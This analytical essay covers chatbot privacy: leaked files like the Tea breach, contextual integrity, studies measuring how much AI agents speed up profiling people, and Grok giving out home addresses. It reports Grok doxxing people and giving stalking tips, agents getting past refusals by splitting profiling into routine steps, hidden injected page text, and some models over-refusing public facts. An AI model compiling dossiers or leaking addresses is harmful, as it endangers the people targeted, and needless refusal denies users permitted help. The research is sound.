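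A journalist who wants to confirm the leak may need very little from the women's files. Engadget reported that 404 Media had matched the address of the exposed storage to one in Tea's Android app. A chatbot could help a journalist make that comparison, or count the licenses in the folder, without giving out anyone's name. These checks do well in the evaluation because the public and the women benefit from knowing that the leak is real. A list of the women would not, because it would add nothing to the story beyond the total.

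### Changing where the record came from

The source of a record can matter too. Suppose the chatbot has a photo of a woman and an address for her. Both might come from the Tea leak, or someone might have scraped them from a dating site where logged-in members could see them. Or she might run a pottery studio and have put her photo and the studio's address on its website for customers.

| Who asks | Stolen from Tea | Scraped from a dating site | Published by the woman |
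|---|---|---|---|
| The woman | Allow | Allow | Allow |
| Security analyst | Allow what the job requires | Allow what the job requires | Allow |
| Journalist | Allow checks on the leak, without naming her | Allow checks on the scraping, without naming her | Allow, including her name |
| Stranger | Refuse | Refuse | Allow the studio's address |

The verdicts are the same if the data was scraped rather than stolen. Like OkCupid's users, the woman wrote her profile for possible partners, and a stranger with a bulk copy isn't one of them. The answer changes for the stranger and the journalist if the woman published the information herself for anyone who might want a pot. If the scraped page were her studio's website, for example, the model could give the stranger the address from the scraped copy.

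Her permission covers only what she published. If a stranger uploads the Tea folder with a list of local potters and asks which of them used the app, the stranger is asking for information that none of the potters put on their websites.

### Whether a record stays tainted

Within days, people had shared the Tea images on 4chan, X and a cybercrime forum. The number of copies is not one of the five parameters, so this sharing did not turn the images into ordinary information, even if a user argues that it did. Each copy has the same subject and information type, and nobody who passed it on had the woman's permission. Nissenbaum makes a similar argument about Facebook. If the norms allow the company to learn a user's sexual orientation only when the user posts it, buying the fact from a data broker doesn't get around the prohibition.

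The analyst may still use the file, though. Leaked information can also gain a legitimate new source. If the woman writes an article about finding herself in the leak, a chatbot can discuss whatever the article reveals.

Copying is simpler than inference, in which someone works out a new fact from old ones. Nissenbaum describes inference as a "data food chain", with raw data at the bottom and conclusions higher up. She borrows an example from the legal scholar Ruth Gavison. At a party, a priest mentions that the first person whose confession he heard had admitted to murder. Another guest later says that he was the first person to confess to that priest. Anyone who heard both remarks can work out that the guest is a murderer, though neither man said so.

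The evaluator has to judge a fact derived from personal data as a separate flow. Companies often assume that if they hold data legitimately, they may draw any conclusion from it. Nissenbaum rejects this assumption, and she also rejects the opposite rule, that restrictions on a conclusion always extend to the data behind it. She compares the derived fact to a fertilizer bomb, which nobody would defend by pointing out that the ingredients are harmless. Regulators sometimes restrict the ingredients too. In 2011 the US Department of Homeland Security proposed that anyone buying more than a set amount of ammonium nitrate fertilizer be required to register.

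The map of Tea users was inferred from raw data. A photo's location is stored as a pair of numbers that most people never see. Nissenbaum calls such readings "data primitives" and admits they are a problem for her theory, because people have no norms about numbers that mean nothing to them. Once someone plots the numbers, they show where a woman took her selfie, which may well be her home, and people have strong norms about that. So if a user asks a chatbot to extract coordinates from a folder of leaked selfies, the chatbot should treat it as a request for the women's locations.

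A model must know where a record came from to apply these steps, but a tidied spreadsheet of names and towns may not show that its data came from Tea. In 2019, Nissenbaum and three colleagues were developing "origin" as an addition to the theory for cases where the type of information no longer gives enough protection.

In *Countering Privacy Nihilism*, Engelmann and Nissenbaum (2025) argue against the view, suggested by some scholars, that there is little point in protecting any particular kind of data if AI can work out anyone's health or politics from their photos and purchases. They think that many striking inference results come from weak studies. In a well-known example, researchers paid online workers to fill in a depression questionnaire, sorted them into depressed and healthy groups, and trained a model to tell the groups apart by the colors of their social media photos. To diagnose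 depression, a clinician would also interview the patient and take a medical history. Engelmann and Nissenbaum call this practice of forcing a complicated idea onto whatever data is easy to get "conceptual overfitting."

That criticism applies to particular studies, and it becomes weaker as models improve. Engelmann and Nissenbaum accept that AI's ability to make inferences creates unprecedented problems for privacy rules. They also argue that the type of information is only one of five parameters, so a developer can still restrict who receives an inference and under what conditions. That argument will hold up better as models improve. If a stranger asks a chatbot to guess which women in the Tea folder are gay, the chatbot should refuse whether or not it would guess correctly.

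### How researchers measure norms

The evaluator needs evidence for claims about norms, and in the Tea case has so far relied on common sense. Researchers often measure norms with factorial vignettes, short scenarios whose details a computer varies at random. Participants rate how appropriate each scenario is, and the researchers compare the ratings to see which details affected them. Kumar and colleagues quote one vignette in which Instagram acquires a year of someone's physical activity data and uses it to infer their political views for a national database.

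In *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots*, Tran, Lu and colleagues used this method to study chat logs, which also turn up in leaks. They gave 300 ChatGPT users in the United States 30 vignettes each, in which someone shared the participant's own conversations. The vignettes varied seven factors: who received the conversations, where the recipient was based, the purpose, which conversations were shared, whether the participant had been asked or told, whether the conversations were anonymous, and whether identifying details had been removed.

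On a 100-point scale, participants gave the scenarios an average of 37.6 for appropriateness and 67.3 for concern. Appropriateness ratings fell by about 4 points if nobody had told the participant about the collection, by 2 points if identifying details remained, and by just over 1 point if the conversations weren't anonymous. Changing the recipient from a hospital to an insurance company made no detectable difference, nor did changing the purpose from research to advertising. Participants found being told without being asked for consent about as acceptable as being asked, which complicates the case for a rule based on consent.

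The results also fit poorly with contextual integrity, under which the recipient should matter a great deal, as it did in the two earlier surveys that Nissenbaum co-wrote. Tran and colleagues suggest that people may object to any sharing of their chat logs, or may care about distinctions that the vignettes didn't include. The study's sample also had a higher share of men, Democrats and college graduates than the country as a whole. None of its vignettes involved leaked files, so a developer shouldn't conclude that people see no difference between giving a stolen license to a stranger and returning it to its owner.

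Surveys of this kind measure which norms people accept. An evaluator still has to judge whether those norms are justified, because a majority can accept a norm that harms a minority.

### Missing and disputed norms

Engelmann and Nissenbaum acknowledge that norms do not cover every possible flow. In *Privacy in Context*, Nissenbaum expected evaluators to compare a new practice with an older one, but audiences kept presenting her with practices with no obvious predecessor. She now thinks an evaluator can describe the flow and go straight to considering interests, values and purposes.

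Disputed norms are harder to handle. Suppose a man finds his own photo among the images from Tea's posts and asks a chatbot to use the folder to work out who posted it. If an evaluator treats the setting as women's safety, the chatbot should protect the identity of the woman who posted it. But the evaluator could also compare Tea to a disciplinary hearing, where the accused can usually expect to know who made the accusation.

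In *The Danger of Contextual Integrity*, law professor Mihailis Diamantis argues that this problem affects the whole theory. Supporters of contextual integrity have compared Google's search engine to a public library, which keeps its readers' searches confidential. Diamantis points out that his local library also asked for his driver's license before lending him a book, so the same comparison would let Google demand identification from everyone who searches. He adds that the theory lists many values, such as freedom, efficiency and democracy, without ranking them. He worries mainly about courts, where large companies could pay for the most persuasive description of a setting, and he does not claim that any rival theory would do better.

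Splitting a request into parts can narrow the disagreement. The chatbot can describe the man's own picture to him without helping him identify the woman. Careful evaluators may still disagree about whether he should also learn her name, even after following the steps. A cautious developer would withhold the name, because nobody can undo a disclosure, while a court can still order one later.

Diamantis also argues that a decision about one setting gives little guidance about the next. This is less of a problem for a developer than for a judge, because a widely used chatbot gets the same kinds of request many times. The developer can settle a disputed case once, write down the reasons and have the model treat every user alike.

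### When leaks become normal

Norms can also erode. Diamantis quotes an admission in *Privacy in Context* that the theory seems to have "no buffer against insidious shifts in practice" that people gradually accept. He describes this as a ratchet. If a judge wrongly blocks a company's data practice, the company can return with a slightly different version, but if the judge wrongly allows it, people get used to it and later judges treat it as the norm. Developers could have the same effect if their chatbots routinely answered questions from leaked files. Users would come to expect it, and refusing would start to look strange.

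Norms do sometimes tighten. Americans once gave out their Social Security numbers fairly freely, and support for restrictions grew after criminals used the numbers for identity fraud. After Edward Snowden revealed in 2013 how much phone call data the US government was collecting, many people demanded limits on records that had attracted little attention before. In both cases the public reacted only after serious harm or a scandal, so this is limited comfort to people whose data leaks in the meantime.

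People can also object to a leak they expect. Participants in the survey by Tran and colleagues tended to doubt that their chatbot conversations would stay private, but still rated most sharing of them as inappropriate.

A developer can slow the erosion by tying the model's rules to the purposes of a setting. For the Tea images, this means asking whether women can still warn each other safely, however often identity documents leak. This only partly answers Diamantis, because people's views about what a setting is for can also drift.

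### A chatbot with no setting of its own

Hospital software is used in health care, but a general-purpose chatbot may discuss a diagnosis, a lease and a breakup in the same hour. Ganesh, More and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy in Context Is Being Overlooked in the Age of General-Purpose LLMs*, argue that this variety encourages developers to look for a single privacy solution for every use. They reviewed 31 papers on protecting what users type into language models, and more than three-quarters proposed a method meant for all uses. All 11 publicly available tools they examined were for general chatbot use. They recommend building models into specific applications, where the developer knows the setting in advance.

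Their subject is users' own prompts, but the difficulty also affects leaked files. Part of the answer is that the setting depends on the information, not the tool. A telephone has no setting of its own either, yet people know that a nurse shouldn't use one to tell a patient's employer about a diagnosis. A leaked file often reveals its original setting. For example, a folder of licenses and selfies plainly comes from some kind of identity check.

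The chatbot may have much less information about where its answer will go. The recipient could be anyone if the chatbot is public, but a more specific application narrows this down. If Tea's security contractor runs a model inside its own system, and only staff working on the breach can log in, the developer knows a good deal about the recipient before anyone types a question.

A model that can't check who is asking can still consider everyone who might plausibly send the same message. Few people have a good reason to ask where the woman in a leaked selfie lives, and a correct answer could put her in danger. But if someone claims to be an analyst and asks how many of the photos contain location data, the model can answer without verifying the claim, because even a liar would learn almost nothing about any particular woman.

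The woman's question about her own license falls in between, because an abusive former husband could type her name and claim to be her. The chatbot could ask for the license number and confirm only whether it appears in the folder. But if a former husband had kept a copy of her license, even this would tell him that she had joined an app for warning other women about men. When merely appearing in a file reveals something dangerous, the chatbot should send the user to the company that held the data, which has a better chance of checking who the user is.

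## How much AI models add to the profiling of individuals

The case for the public-availability test rests partly on the claim that a refusal changes little because the user could find the information anyway. Researchers can check this by measuring uplift, which is how much more a person achieves with an AI model than with the tools they had before. Refusing hardly protects the target if a chatbot would save a stalker only a minute, but it may end the search if the stalker would otherwise have to search for a week or pay a private investigator.

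Under contextual integrity, an inappropriate flow of personal data remains inappropriate even when an AI model adds little to a user's ability to profile someone. Developers still need to know how much the model adds, because this helps them distinguish refusals that protect somebody from those that only annoy the user.

### What an uplift study needs

An uplift study measures how much an AI model helps people do a task, such as finding the home addresses of 50 consenting volunteers. All participants get ordinary tools, such as search engines and spreadsheets, and a random half also get an AI model. The group without the model is the baseline, and researchers compare the two groups' success, time or cost.

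*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) avoids "uplift" as a main term because the word does not specify a study's design, the quantity it estimates or the direction of the effect. Claims about profiling are vague in a similar way. For example, "fifty times cheaper" could mean cheaper than a trained investigator, a graduate student or an older computer program.

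Studies of how much AI helps people also need enough participants to detect rare successes. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) suggests at least 100 people with AI access as a starting point for detecting a success that happens about 1% of the time. That is low, because a group of 100 has only a 63% chance of including at least one such success, and raising the chance to 95% takes about 300 people. Rare successes also matter in profiling, since a tool that helps one persistent stalker in a hundred can do serious harm while barely changing the average result.

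None of the profiling studies below compared people who had an AI model with people who did not. The researchers had AI systems work largely on their own and compared them with baselines ranging from professional investigators to simple text-matching programs.

### Thirty researchers and three students

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Profiling for Pennies*, built an agent called IcebergExplorer and tested it on 30 consenting people, chosen at random from the first authors at a recent computer science conference. Given only a full name and an affiliation, the agent searched only public pages, in up to five rounds. It kept a list of facts, corrected it as it read, and used the gaps to decide what to look for next. It could also interpret photos.

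Two annotators checked every web address and every fact by hand. They removed duplicates and counted facts in the smallest form they could verify. Both labeled about 30% of the material, and they agreed on more than 95% of that shared portion. For the human baseline, Chen and colleagues averaged the results of three computer science PhD students, whom they call "human experts", on the same profiling task.

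In the table below, the last two columns follow from the published counts, times and accuracy rates.

| Who searched | Facts per person | Seconds | Accuracy | Correct facts | Correct facts per minute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PhD students | 15.4 | 1,094 | 100% | 15.4 | 0.8 |
| Agent on GPT-4o | 70.3 | 315 | 92% | 65.0 | 12.4 |
| Agent on GPT-4.1 | 100.7 | 810 | 79% | 79.8 | 5.9 |
| Agent on Gemini 2.5 Pro | 95.9 | 1,257 | 93% | 89.3 | 4.3 |
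| GPT-4o with ordinary web search | 7.6 | 13 | 71% | 5.4 | 25.0 |

The agent on GPT-4o found correct facts about 15 times as fast as the students, and the agent on Gemini about five times as fast. But speed is a poor guide to harm, since GPT-4o with ordinary web search has the highest rate in the table only because it stopped after 13 seconds with about five correct facts. The total number of correct facts is a better measure of how exposed a person is, and the three agents found four to six times as many as the students.

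The GPT-4o agent's total of 65 correct facts per person is probably too high. The agent refused 30% of the time, and its published averages fit a group of 22 people rather than 30, so they seem to leave out the refusals. Counting the other eight people as zero would lower the total to about 48.

Chen and colleagues say in their abstract that the system reaches over 90% accuracy "within 10 minutes at a cost under $3", but this combines one model's speed with another's price. In this experiment, only the GPT-4o agent was that fast and that accurate. The $3 figure is for the Gemini agent, which took almost 21 minutes, longer than the students took. The GPT-4.1 agent took more than 10 minutes and did not exceed 90% accuracy.

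### Why the students found so little

The students used 14.6 pages per person and the Gemini agent used 12.8, but the students recorded about one fact per page while the agent recorded seven or eight. A page about a conference talk might give someone's job, research field, co-authors and city, and a student who wrote down only the job would get credit for one fact. Part of the gap may reflect how thoroughly each side took notes. Thorough notes are useful to anyone compiling a dossier, but the comparison doesn't show that the students couldn't find what the agents found. The students also stopped after about 18 minutes on average, while a jealous former partner might keep searching for weeks.

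The students made no mistakes, though. The GPT-4o agent got about five facts wrong per person, and the GPT-4.1 agent about 21. A wrong fact in a dossier can also be dangerous, for example if it leads an angry stranger to the home of somebody with the same name.

The type of fact matters as much as the number. Chen and colleagues had people rate categories of personal information for sensitivity on a scale of 1 to 7. Health and finances scored highest, at 7.0 each, and the agents found almost nothing about either. The agents found the most about accomplishments, such as publications and awards, which scored 3.1. They also found some locations (6.9) and contact details (6.8), and were right about these roughly 86% of the time.

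A count of facts can also obscure how revealing a single conclusion is. A volunteer in a second experiment had posted about restaurants and cafes, with times and locations attached. None of the posts was sensitive, but the agent used the pattern to work out the volunteer's weekly commute between two cities, the location of the family home and a rough level of wealth. The volunteer confirmed all of this and was shocked by it.

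In that second experiment, 30 volunteers of varied ages and occupations checked the facts the agent found about them. The agent, running on GPT-4.1, found 67.8 facts per person in 361 seconds, and the volunteers confirmed 92% of them. These figures fit the abstract's ten minutes much better. Only 70% of the links held up, compared with more than 99% when the same model profiled the conference authors. No human searched for information about these volunteers, so the experiment measures how much the agent can find, but not how much more it finds than a person would.

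Three-quarters of the volunteers learned of information that someone had published about them without their consent. The researchers used the agent's reports to help volunteers request removals, some of which succeeded. A model that refused every profiling request would also refuse people who ask for a profile of themselves.

### When the models refused

Chen and colleagues also recorded how often models declined to profile the 30 conference authors. Without web search, DeepSeek V3 never refused, GPT-4o refused 10% of the time, Doubao 1.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Pro each refused 70% of the time, and Qwen3 Coder refused 97% of the time. With search turned on, the models answered every request, except in Gemini's deep-research mode, which carries out longer searches by itself and refused all 30.

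Chen and colleagues conclude that commercial models lack a safeguard against such requests. But part of the drop from 97% to zero may have occurred because models without search usually have no information about a junior researcher and decline for that reason. Almost everything they did say was wrong. The change of interface may also have contributed, because the researchers tested the models without search through a programming interface and the models with search through the companies' own websites, where a model may run under different instructions.

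Inside IcebergExplorer, Gemini refused only 3% of the time. The agent splits the job into small steps, such as rating a search result or pulling facts out of a page, and each step looks like routine text processing. Chen and colleagues then added an instruction telling the models not to help profile private individuals, which stopped 7% of GPT-4o's steps at one stage but had no effect on the other stages or on the other three models. They also hid text in the pages the agent read, as a person might on their own website, to confuse it or feed it false facts, but this worked at most 0.23% of the time. A developer who measures refusals only on direct requests will therefore learn little about what the model does inside someone else's program.

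Newer models can also refuse too much. According to *ToolSmith* (2026), a paper on agents that search with text and images, GPT-5 declined some questions about real people even when the answer was a widely indexed fact about a public figure. As a result, it scored below much smaller models on some tests.

Some answers fall between helping and refusing. In *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant?* (2026), ChatGPT outlined how to classify people's politics from their writing but declined to supply a runnable script. The outline would probably be enough for an experienced programmer to write the script, but not for a novice, and a simple refusal rate would not capture that difference.

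### How people react to being profiled

Chen and colleagues surveyed 60 people who had not taken part in the experiments about how invasive they consider profiling. The participants imagined a stranger looking into them in six situations, including dating, online gaming and contact with neighbours. They were least bothered by facts stated openly online, more bothered by facts inferred from a single source, and most bothered by conclusions that combined several sources.

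The researchers then asked participants whether a stranger who systematically profiles someone from public data invades that person's privacy. The answers ranged from "not an invasion" to "very severe invasion". Chen and colleagues take this as support for contextual integrity. It could equally mean that some participants accept the public-availability test in principle but dislike what it permits. The sample was also narrow, since the researchers recruited through institutional mailing lists and academic networks, and 69% of participants were men.

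Chen and colleagues also studied the reaction to a complaint posted on the Chinese social network Xiaohongshu. The writer had taken part in several competitions as a student, and the university had published promotional articles with the writer's name, major and photo. The writer objected at the time, and a teacher responded with a pep talk. Later the writer realized that anyone could find the articles in the messaging app WeChat by searching for a name and a region. By June 2025 the post had more than 13,000 likes and 2,159 comments.

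The researchers used a language model to sort the comments by theme and checked a tenth of them by hand. Helplessness was the most prominent feeling and "consent" the most prominent demand. Some commenters had reacted to the post by trying to find information on themselves or other people.

The case is good evidence that people can resent a search result even when a university has openly published everything in it. It is weaker evidence about AI, because the student complained about a search function and the post doesn't show what a language model added to it. People who comment on such a post are also likely to be more worried than average.

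### Profiles drawn from people's own writing

Leaked chat logs resemble forum posts more than conference pages, because people reveal themselves in chats and forum posts without meaning to. *Automated Profile Inference with Language Model Agents* (Du, Li et al., 2025) describes AutoProfiler, a system built for this kind of text. Its four cooperating agents collect a user's posts, infer facts from them and resolve contradictions.

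The researchers tested the system on 250 very active Reddit users, who had written an average of 857 posts and comments each in five months. It inferred about 86 facts per user, including health conditions and family troubles. There were no true profiles to compare these with, so two of the researchers judged whether each of 1,000 sampled inferences was correct. On Twitter, where the researchers could check more against public information, between 82% and 91% of the inferences were right, depending on the model and the group of users. GPT-5 did best. GPT-4 checked the inferences about celebrities using what it had learned about them in training.

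Du and colleagues report that AutoProfiler is 120 times as fast as a human profiler and 50 times cheaper. For the human baseline, the researchers profiled Twitter users themselves, taking about an hour per user, which they priced at an assumed $30. GPT-4 took 30 seconds and cost $0.59. But the researchers' hour included looking things up online, while AutoProfiler reads only the user's posts. The calculation also ignores any difference in quality between the two profiles. The ratios are therefore rough estimates of labor saved, and the gain could be much larger or smaller if properly measured.

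The researchers then tested whether a profile could reveal who a Reddit user was. They picked the ten users with the most identifying details and searched LinkedIn by hand for people who matched. They narrowed the candidates to five or fewer for each user, and to a single person for one user. Users who had written less were harder to find. About 88 possible matches remained for those with fewer than 300 comments, compared with 10 for those with more than 800.

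Du and colleagues also noticed that users who revealed sensitive facts tended to withhold identifying ones. A breach can defeat that precaution. If a forum's account file leaks, it may connect each username to an email address, and a model would no longer have to infer whose health problems the posts describe.

In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) automated the identification step too. They took 338 users of the forum Hacker News who had linked to their own LinkedIn pages, removed names and other direct identifiers, and had an agent with web search try to identify each person. It correctly identified 226 (67%) and named the wrong person 25 times. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4. The researchers acknowledge that people who link their accounts are easier to identify than people who are trying to hide.

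The researchers also ran a smaller test on material that more closely resembles leaked chat logs. Anthropic had published partly redacted transcripts in which 125 scientists told an AI interviewer how they used AI in their work. The researchers gave their agent profiles of 33 of these scientists. By the researchers' own judgment, the agent named nine correctly and two wrongly. It refused or gave no answer for the rest.

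Lermen and colleagues compared language models with an older matching method by having both link a set of Hacker News users to their LinkedIn profiles. With both methods set to be right in 99% of the matches they proposed, the older method linked 0.1% of the users and the language models linked 45%. The researchers think the models differ from a skilled investigator mainly in cost, since the investigator would recognize the same clues.

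### From a profile to a tailored approach

Someone who wants to deceive a person needs a profile that suggests what to say. In *Social-HUMINT*, Casoria and Romano (2026) tested a system for building such profiles with 14 cybersecurity professionals from a professional network. The system collected what a logged-in user could see of each person on LinkedIn and Facebook, then inferred traits such as interests and writing tone. Profiling took 508 seconds and cost about $0.16 per person.

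The participants checked the results themselves. Of the facts the system copied from their pages, 98% were right, and it missed about 3% of the facts it should have found. Together, these give an F1 score of 97.3%. The participants rated the inferred traits 4.73 out of 5 on average.

Participants also ranked four options for each of 12 questions designed to show what kind of approach would appeal to them. The system predicted their first choice about 52% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing. It did best on questions about how to communicate with them. No participant was sent a deceptive message, so the study measured how well the system could personalize an approach but not whether the approach would succeed.

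Casoria and Romano compared the system with two conventional programs. One searched for fixed text patterns and scored 28%, and the other picked out names, places and dates and scored 17%. Both scores are very easy to beat. A person can read a job title off a LinkedIn page without software, so the comparison provides little evidence of how much the system would help a human attacker.

### A comparison with professional investigators

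The best comparison with human investigators so far is in *AI Agents Enable Mass Profiling* (Paleka, Lermen and colleagues, December 2026), by some of the researchers behind the Hacker News study. AI agents and professional investigators had to answer intrusive questions about the families, relationships and whereabouts of consenting volunteers, using only sources that anyone can query online. The agents did as well as the investigators at one-eighteenth of the cost. According to 爱范儿's *AI 已经能开盒所有人* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study, the agents cost $16 and the investigators nearly $300.

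In a separate part of the study, the agent wrote full dossiers on about 140 people. They averaged 12,800 words and 12 photos, and cost about $100 each. The 89 volunteers who read theirs to the end gave them 8.2 out of 10 for accuracy, and 80% were shocked by at least one finding. One volunteer confirmed that the agent had exposed an affair from the overlap between two relationships. Another had not expected the agent to link them to their father, because neither of them had ever mentioned the connection publicly. Twenty-seven percent thought the dossier could seriously harm them or someone close to them.

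The volunteers' median estimate was that their dossiers would each have taken a person 30 hours to compile. They were guessing, since they had not done the work, so the comparison with the investigators is better evidence. That comparison also fits the earlier view that AI has lowered the price of an investigation more than it has raised the quality. But the price largely determines who gets investigated, because few people would pay $300 to satisfy their curiosity about a neighbour and many more might pay $16.

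Given these results, a model that refuses to compile a dossier from scattered sources could leave the user to spend hundreds of dollars or many hours on it, unless another model will do the job. This weakens the argument that refusing merely delays the user by a minute, though that may be true when somebody wants one fact from one page.

When one AI model refuses to profile someone, another will often do it. Du and colleagues ran AutoProfiler on Llama-3, which anyone can download, and it was at least 82% accurate in every group of Twitter users. A single developer's refusal therefore prevents less harm than AI models as a whole make possible. It still prevents some, because downloading and running a model takes skill and equipment. Du and colleagues used four data-center chips, which a curious neighbour is unlikely to own.

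### The gap in the evidence on breached data

Almost all of this research used material that was public or open to any logged-in user. Casoria and Romano list breach databases among the sources that future work could add. *Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations* (2026) reviews research on OSINT, which means gathering information about a target from openly accessible sources. It discusses a group of studies on automated collection, none of which tested dark web content, where stolen files often circulate, or deliberately falsified sources. The lack of tests on falsified sources is a serious gap because sellers pad stolen data with fake records.

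A model could add more or less to profiling from breached data than these studies suggest. If the user has the shop's customer file and wants the neighbour's address, a spreadsheet finds it in seconds and a chatbot adds almost nothing. The case for refusing then depends mostly on the norms the request would breach. A model adds more when the data is a folder of 144,000 chat logs, because no ordinary search would bring together everything that one person had revealed in passing. A leaked record can also give an agent a better starting point than a name and an affiliation.

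The people in these studies were also unusual. Computer scientists have public publication lists, and AutoProfiler's Reddit users wrote several comments a day. Chen and colleagues therefore treat their own results as a likely upper limit. The neighbour may have no public profile at all. An agent restricted to public pages would then find little about her, and the shop's file might contain most of the information available.

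The earlier studies tested models that are now old. Chen and colleagues used GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and most of AutoProfiler's results come from models released in 2024. The accuracy figures in these studies probably understate what current models can do. The refusal rates are harder to extrapolate, because developers can make a new model stricter or more permissive.

Researchers could directly test how much chatbots add to profiling by building a realistic leaked archive from invented people, or from records donated by volunteers, and asking several hundred participants to find particular facts in it. Half would use a chatbot and half would use ordinary search tools. Scoring would need care because, as *Beyond Data Privacy* (2025) points out, making a model choose from a fixed list of answers simplifies grading but doesn't measure what the model could infer without the list.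 The researchers would also have to test lookups in a table separately from searches through chat logs, because an average of the two wouldn't show how much a chatbot helps with either task.

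## Requests to compile a profile of a person

Many people who want to know about someone have only a name, not a leaked file, and ask a chatbot with web search to find the rest. The pages the chatbot reads may all be public, so a developer who wants it to refuse can't simply argue that the information was stolen, and has to object to combining it into a profile.

### Why joining records creates a new flow

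Consider a woman who works in a pharmacy. Four facts about her are online, each next to her full name.

| Where it appears | What it shows | Who it was for |
|---|---|---|
| A council's planning website | She objects to a new bakery because she lives opposite the site | Planning officials and other residents |
| A gardening group | The magnolia beside her green front door | Other gardeners |
| A running club's newsletter | She leads the Tuesday group, which sets off at seven and gets back at half past eight | Club members |
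| The pharmacy's website | She is at the counter on weekdays from nine to six | Customers |

Each fact alone is nearly useless to a stranger. The planning objection narrows her home to the six houses facing the site, and thousands of houses have a green door like hers. But a stranger with both facts can look at the six houses in online street photos and pick out hers. The other two pages show when she is out and roughly when she walks home on Tuesday nights.

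Compiling the profile changes the information type from an opinion, a photo of a tree, a running schedule and some opening hours to a home address with a timetable. It also changes the recipients, because officials, gardeners, runners and customers each got the piece that concerned them, while the stranger gets all four. The purpose changes too, and is now to find her. Purpose is close to how the recipient uses the information, which Datta proposed as a sixth parameter in addition to Nissenbaum's five.

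The chatbot made it possible for someone to wait outside the woman's house by working out her address from published facts that nobody had put together. A skeptic could say that it revealed nothing, because the address was already implicit in those facts. That is true in a logical sense, but a theorem is also implicit in its axioms, and a mathematician who proves it still tells people something new.

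A new flow isn't necessarily a bad one. A reporter who links a mayor's declared interests to a company register and a list of council contracts also combines sources, and may find that the mayor's brother won a road repair contract. A rule against combining sources would stop the reporter as well as the stranger. The aggregation argument therefore establishes only that a developer should treat the combined answer as a flow of its own. The developer still has to ask whether this kind of information about this person should go to this recipient.

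### Does the model only save time?

A defender of the public-availability test can accept all of this and still argue that the stranger would have worked out the address anyway. On this view, the chatbot only saves the stranger an afternoon of work, and refusing would only annoy people.

The afternoon of work needed to compile a profile by hand sometimes deters a stranger. The stranger has to know that planning objections are online, which many people don't, and stay angry or infatuated long enough to finish. A stranger working by hand also has to choose a target, whereas a chatbot could repeat the search for every woman in the running club. The study that compared AI agents with professional investigators found that the agents cost far less, which matters to somebody acting on a whim.

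The argument also has a logical gap, because if the chatbot saves only a minute, refusing delays an honest user by only a minute. Suppose 1,000 people ask for a private person's address and ten of them mean harm. If a refusal makes one person in ten give up, it stops one dangerous search and 99 harmless ones. If it makes half of them give up, it stops five dangerous searches and 495 harmless ones. In both cases of this invented example, refusing stops 99 harmless searches for every dangerous one. The time saved affects how many searches a refusal stops, but it doesn't show whether refusing does more good than harm.

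That calculation assumes that both groups give up equally often. A determined stalker will probably persist longer than someone sending a thank-you card, which weakens the case for refusal. But the card sender can usually reach the person another way, such as through an employer, while the stalker may not want to do this because it alerts the target. If a chatbot withholds the address but helps with a message, the honest user loses very little, so a refusal is much easier to defend when it comes with an alternative.

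### Grok and the 33 names

Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, has given out home addresses on request. An early case involved a public figure, Dave Portnoy, who founded the sports media company Barstool Sports. In late November 2025 he posted a photo of the vandalized lawn of his Florida home on the social network X. The photo contained no address. Another user admired the mailbox and asked Grok where it was, and Grok replied publicly with a street address. According to Wilkins in *Grok Appears to Have Doxxed Dave Portnoy's Home Address*, X's counter showed more than 1.3 million views of the reply. Portnoy did not confirm the address, but images on Google Street View seemed to show the same yard.

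Reporters at the news site Futurism then tried the free web version of Grok on people who were not public figures. They entered 33 names, with prompts as short as a name followed by the word "address". Harrison Dupré, in *Elon Musk's Grok AI Is Doxxing Home Addresses of Everyday People*, gave the results in December 2025:

| What Grok returned | Names |
|---|---|
| The person's current home address | 10 |
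| A former home address | 7 |
| The person's work address | 4 |
| Addresses and other details of someone else | "a dozen" |

Grok refused outright only once. The rows add up to 33 without that refusal, so the last figure is probably approximate or some of the groups overlap.

The reporters asked only for addresses, but Grok often added phone numbers, email addresses and lists of relatives with their addresses. It also named several of one person's children. Twice it produced two lists of people for the user to choose between, and one list contained the target's real current address. Developers often use such choices to improve a model, so a user who picked the more revealing list could have been training Grok to give more answers like it.

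Harrison Dupré does not explain how the reporters chose the names, so the results do not show that Grok could find the addresses of 30% of Americans. Ten correct addresses are still enough to show that xAI had no effective safeguard against a direct request for an address. The wrong answers are also worrying, because they could send a violent person after a stranger.

ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude all declined similar prompts from Futurism, citing privacy. These refusals are reassuring about requests for an address, but less so about requests for a profile. In the experiment by Chen and colleagues, nearly every commercial model with web search agreed to profile a named researcher. A model may have learned to refuse requests containing the word "address" without learning to refuse a task that reveals the address in the process.

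xAI did not respond to Futurism's request for comment. On December 8 Cluley (2025), in *Privacy concerns raised as Grok AI found to be a stalker's best friend*, reported that Grok had also given detailed instructions for stalking and surveillance. If xAI tightened Grok after that, it did not solve the problem. In February 2026 Grok reportedly gave out an adult performer's legal name and date of birth when nobody had asked for them, according to AI Incident Database's *Incident 1443*. The performer, who had worked to keep both private, said that impersonators then began using the legal name. This case rests on a single report.

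### Data brokers as the source

Sherman (2026), in *Dear Chatbots*, written for the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an American advocacy group, points out that Futurism's screenshots showed Grok crediting a data broker for at least some of these addresses. Grok did not need stolen files to find them. People-search brokers copy public records, link them to a name and sell the result, often for a few dollars and without seriously checking the buyer. Sherman writes that abusers have used these brokers for decades to find, assault and even kill people, most often women, and that people planning political violence now use them to find public servants.

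Sherman argues, much as the US Supreme Court did in its 1989 ruling on rap sheets, that digitizing a public record changes its privacy context. A broker's customer needs only a name and perhaps an approximate age, and doesn't have to know where the target lives or visit an office. In Grok's case, the broker had already combined records from many offices before Grok combined the broker's listing with other pages.

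In Grok's defense, it passed on information that anyone could look up. Harrison Dupré accepts that the brokers' databases generally don't break federal privacy law, but argues that people find them crowded and confusing, while Grok quickly checks them against social media, workplace websites and school records. Nobody timed the two methods, though, and a people-search site might produce the same address in a minute for a person with an unusual name. The main objection to Grok in such a case is that it broke the norms under which the information was recorded, for example by helping strangers visit a homeowner with records the county keeps for tax purposes.

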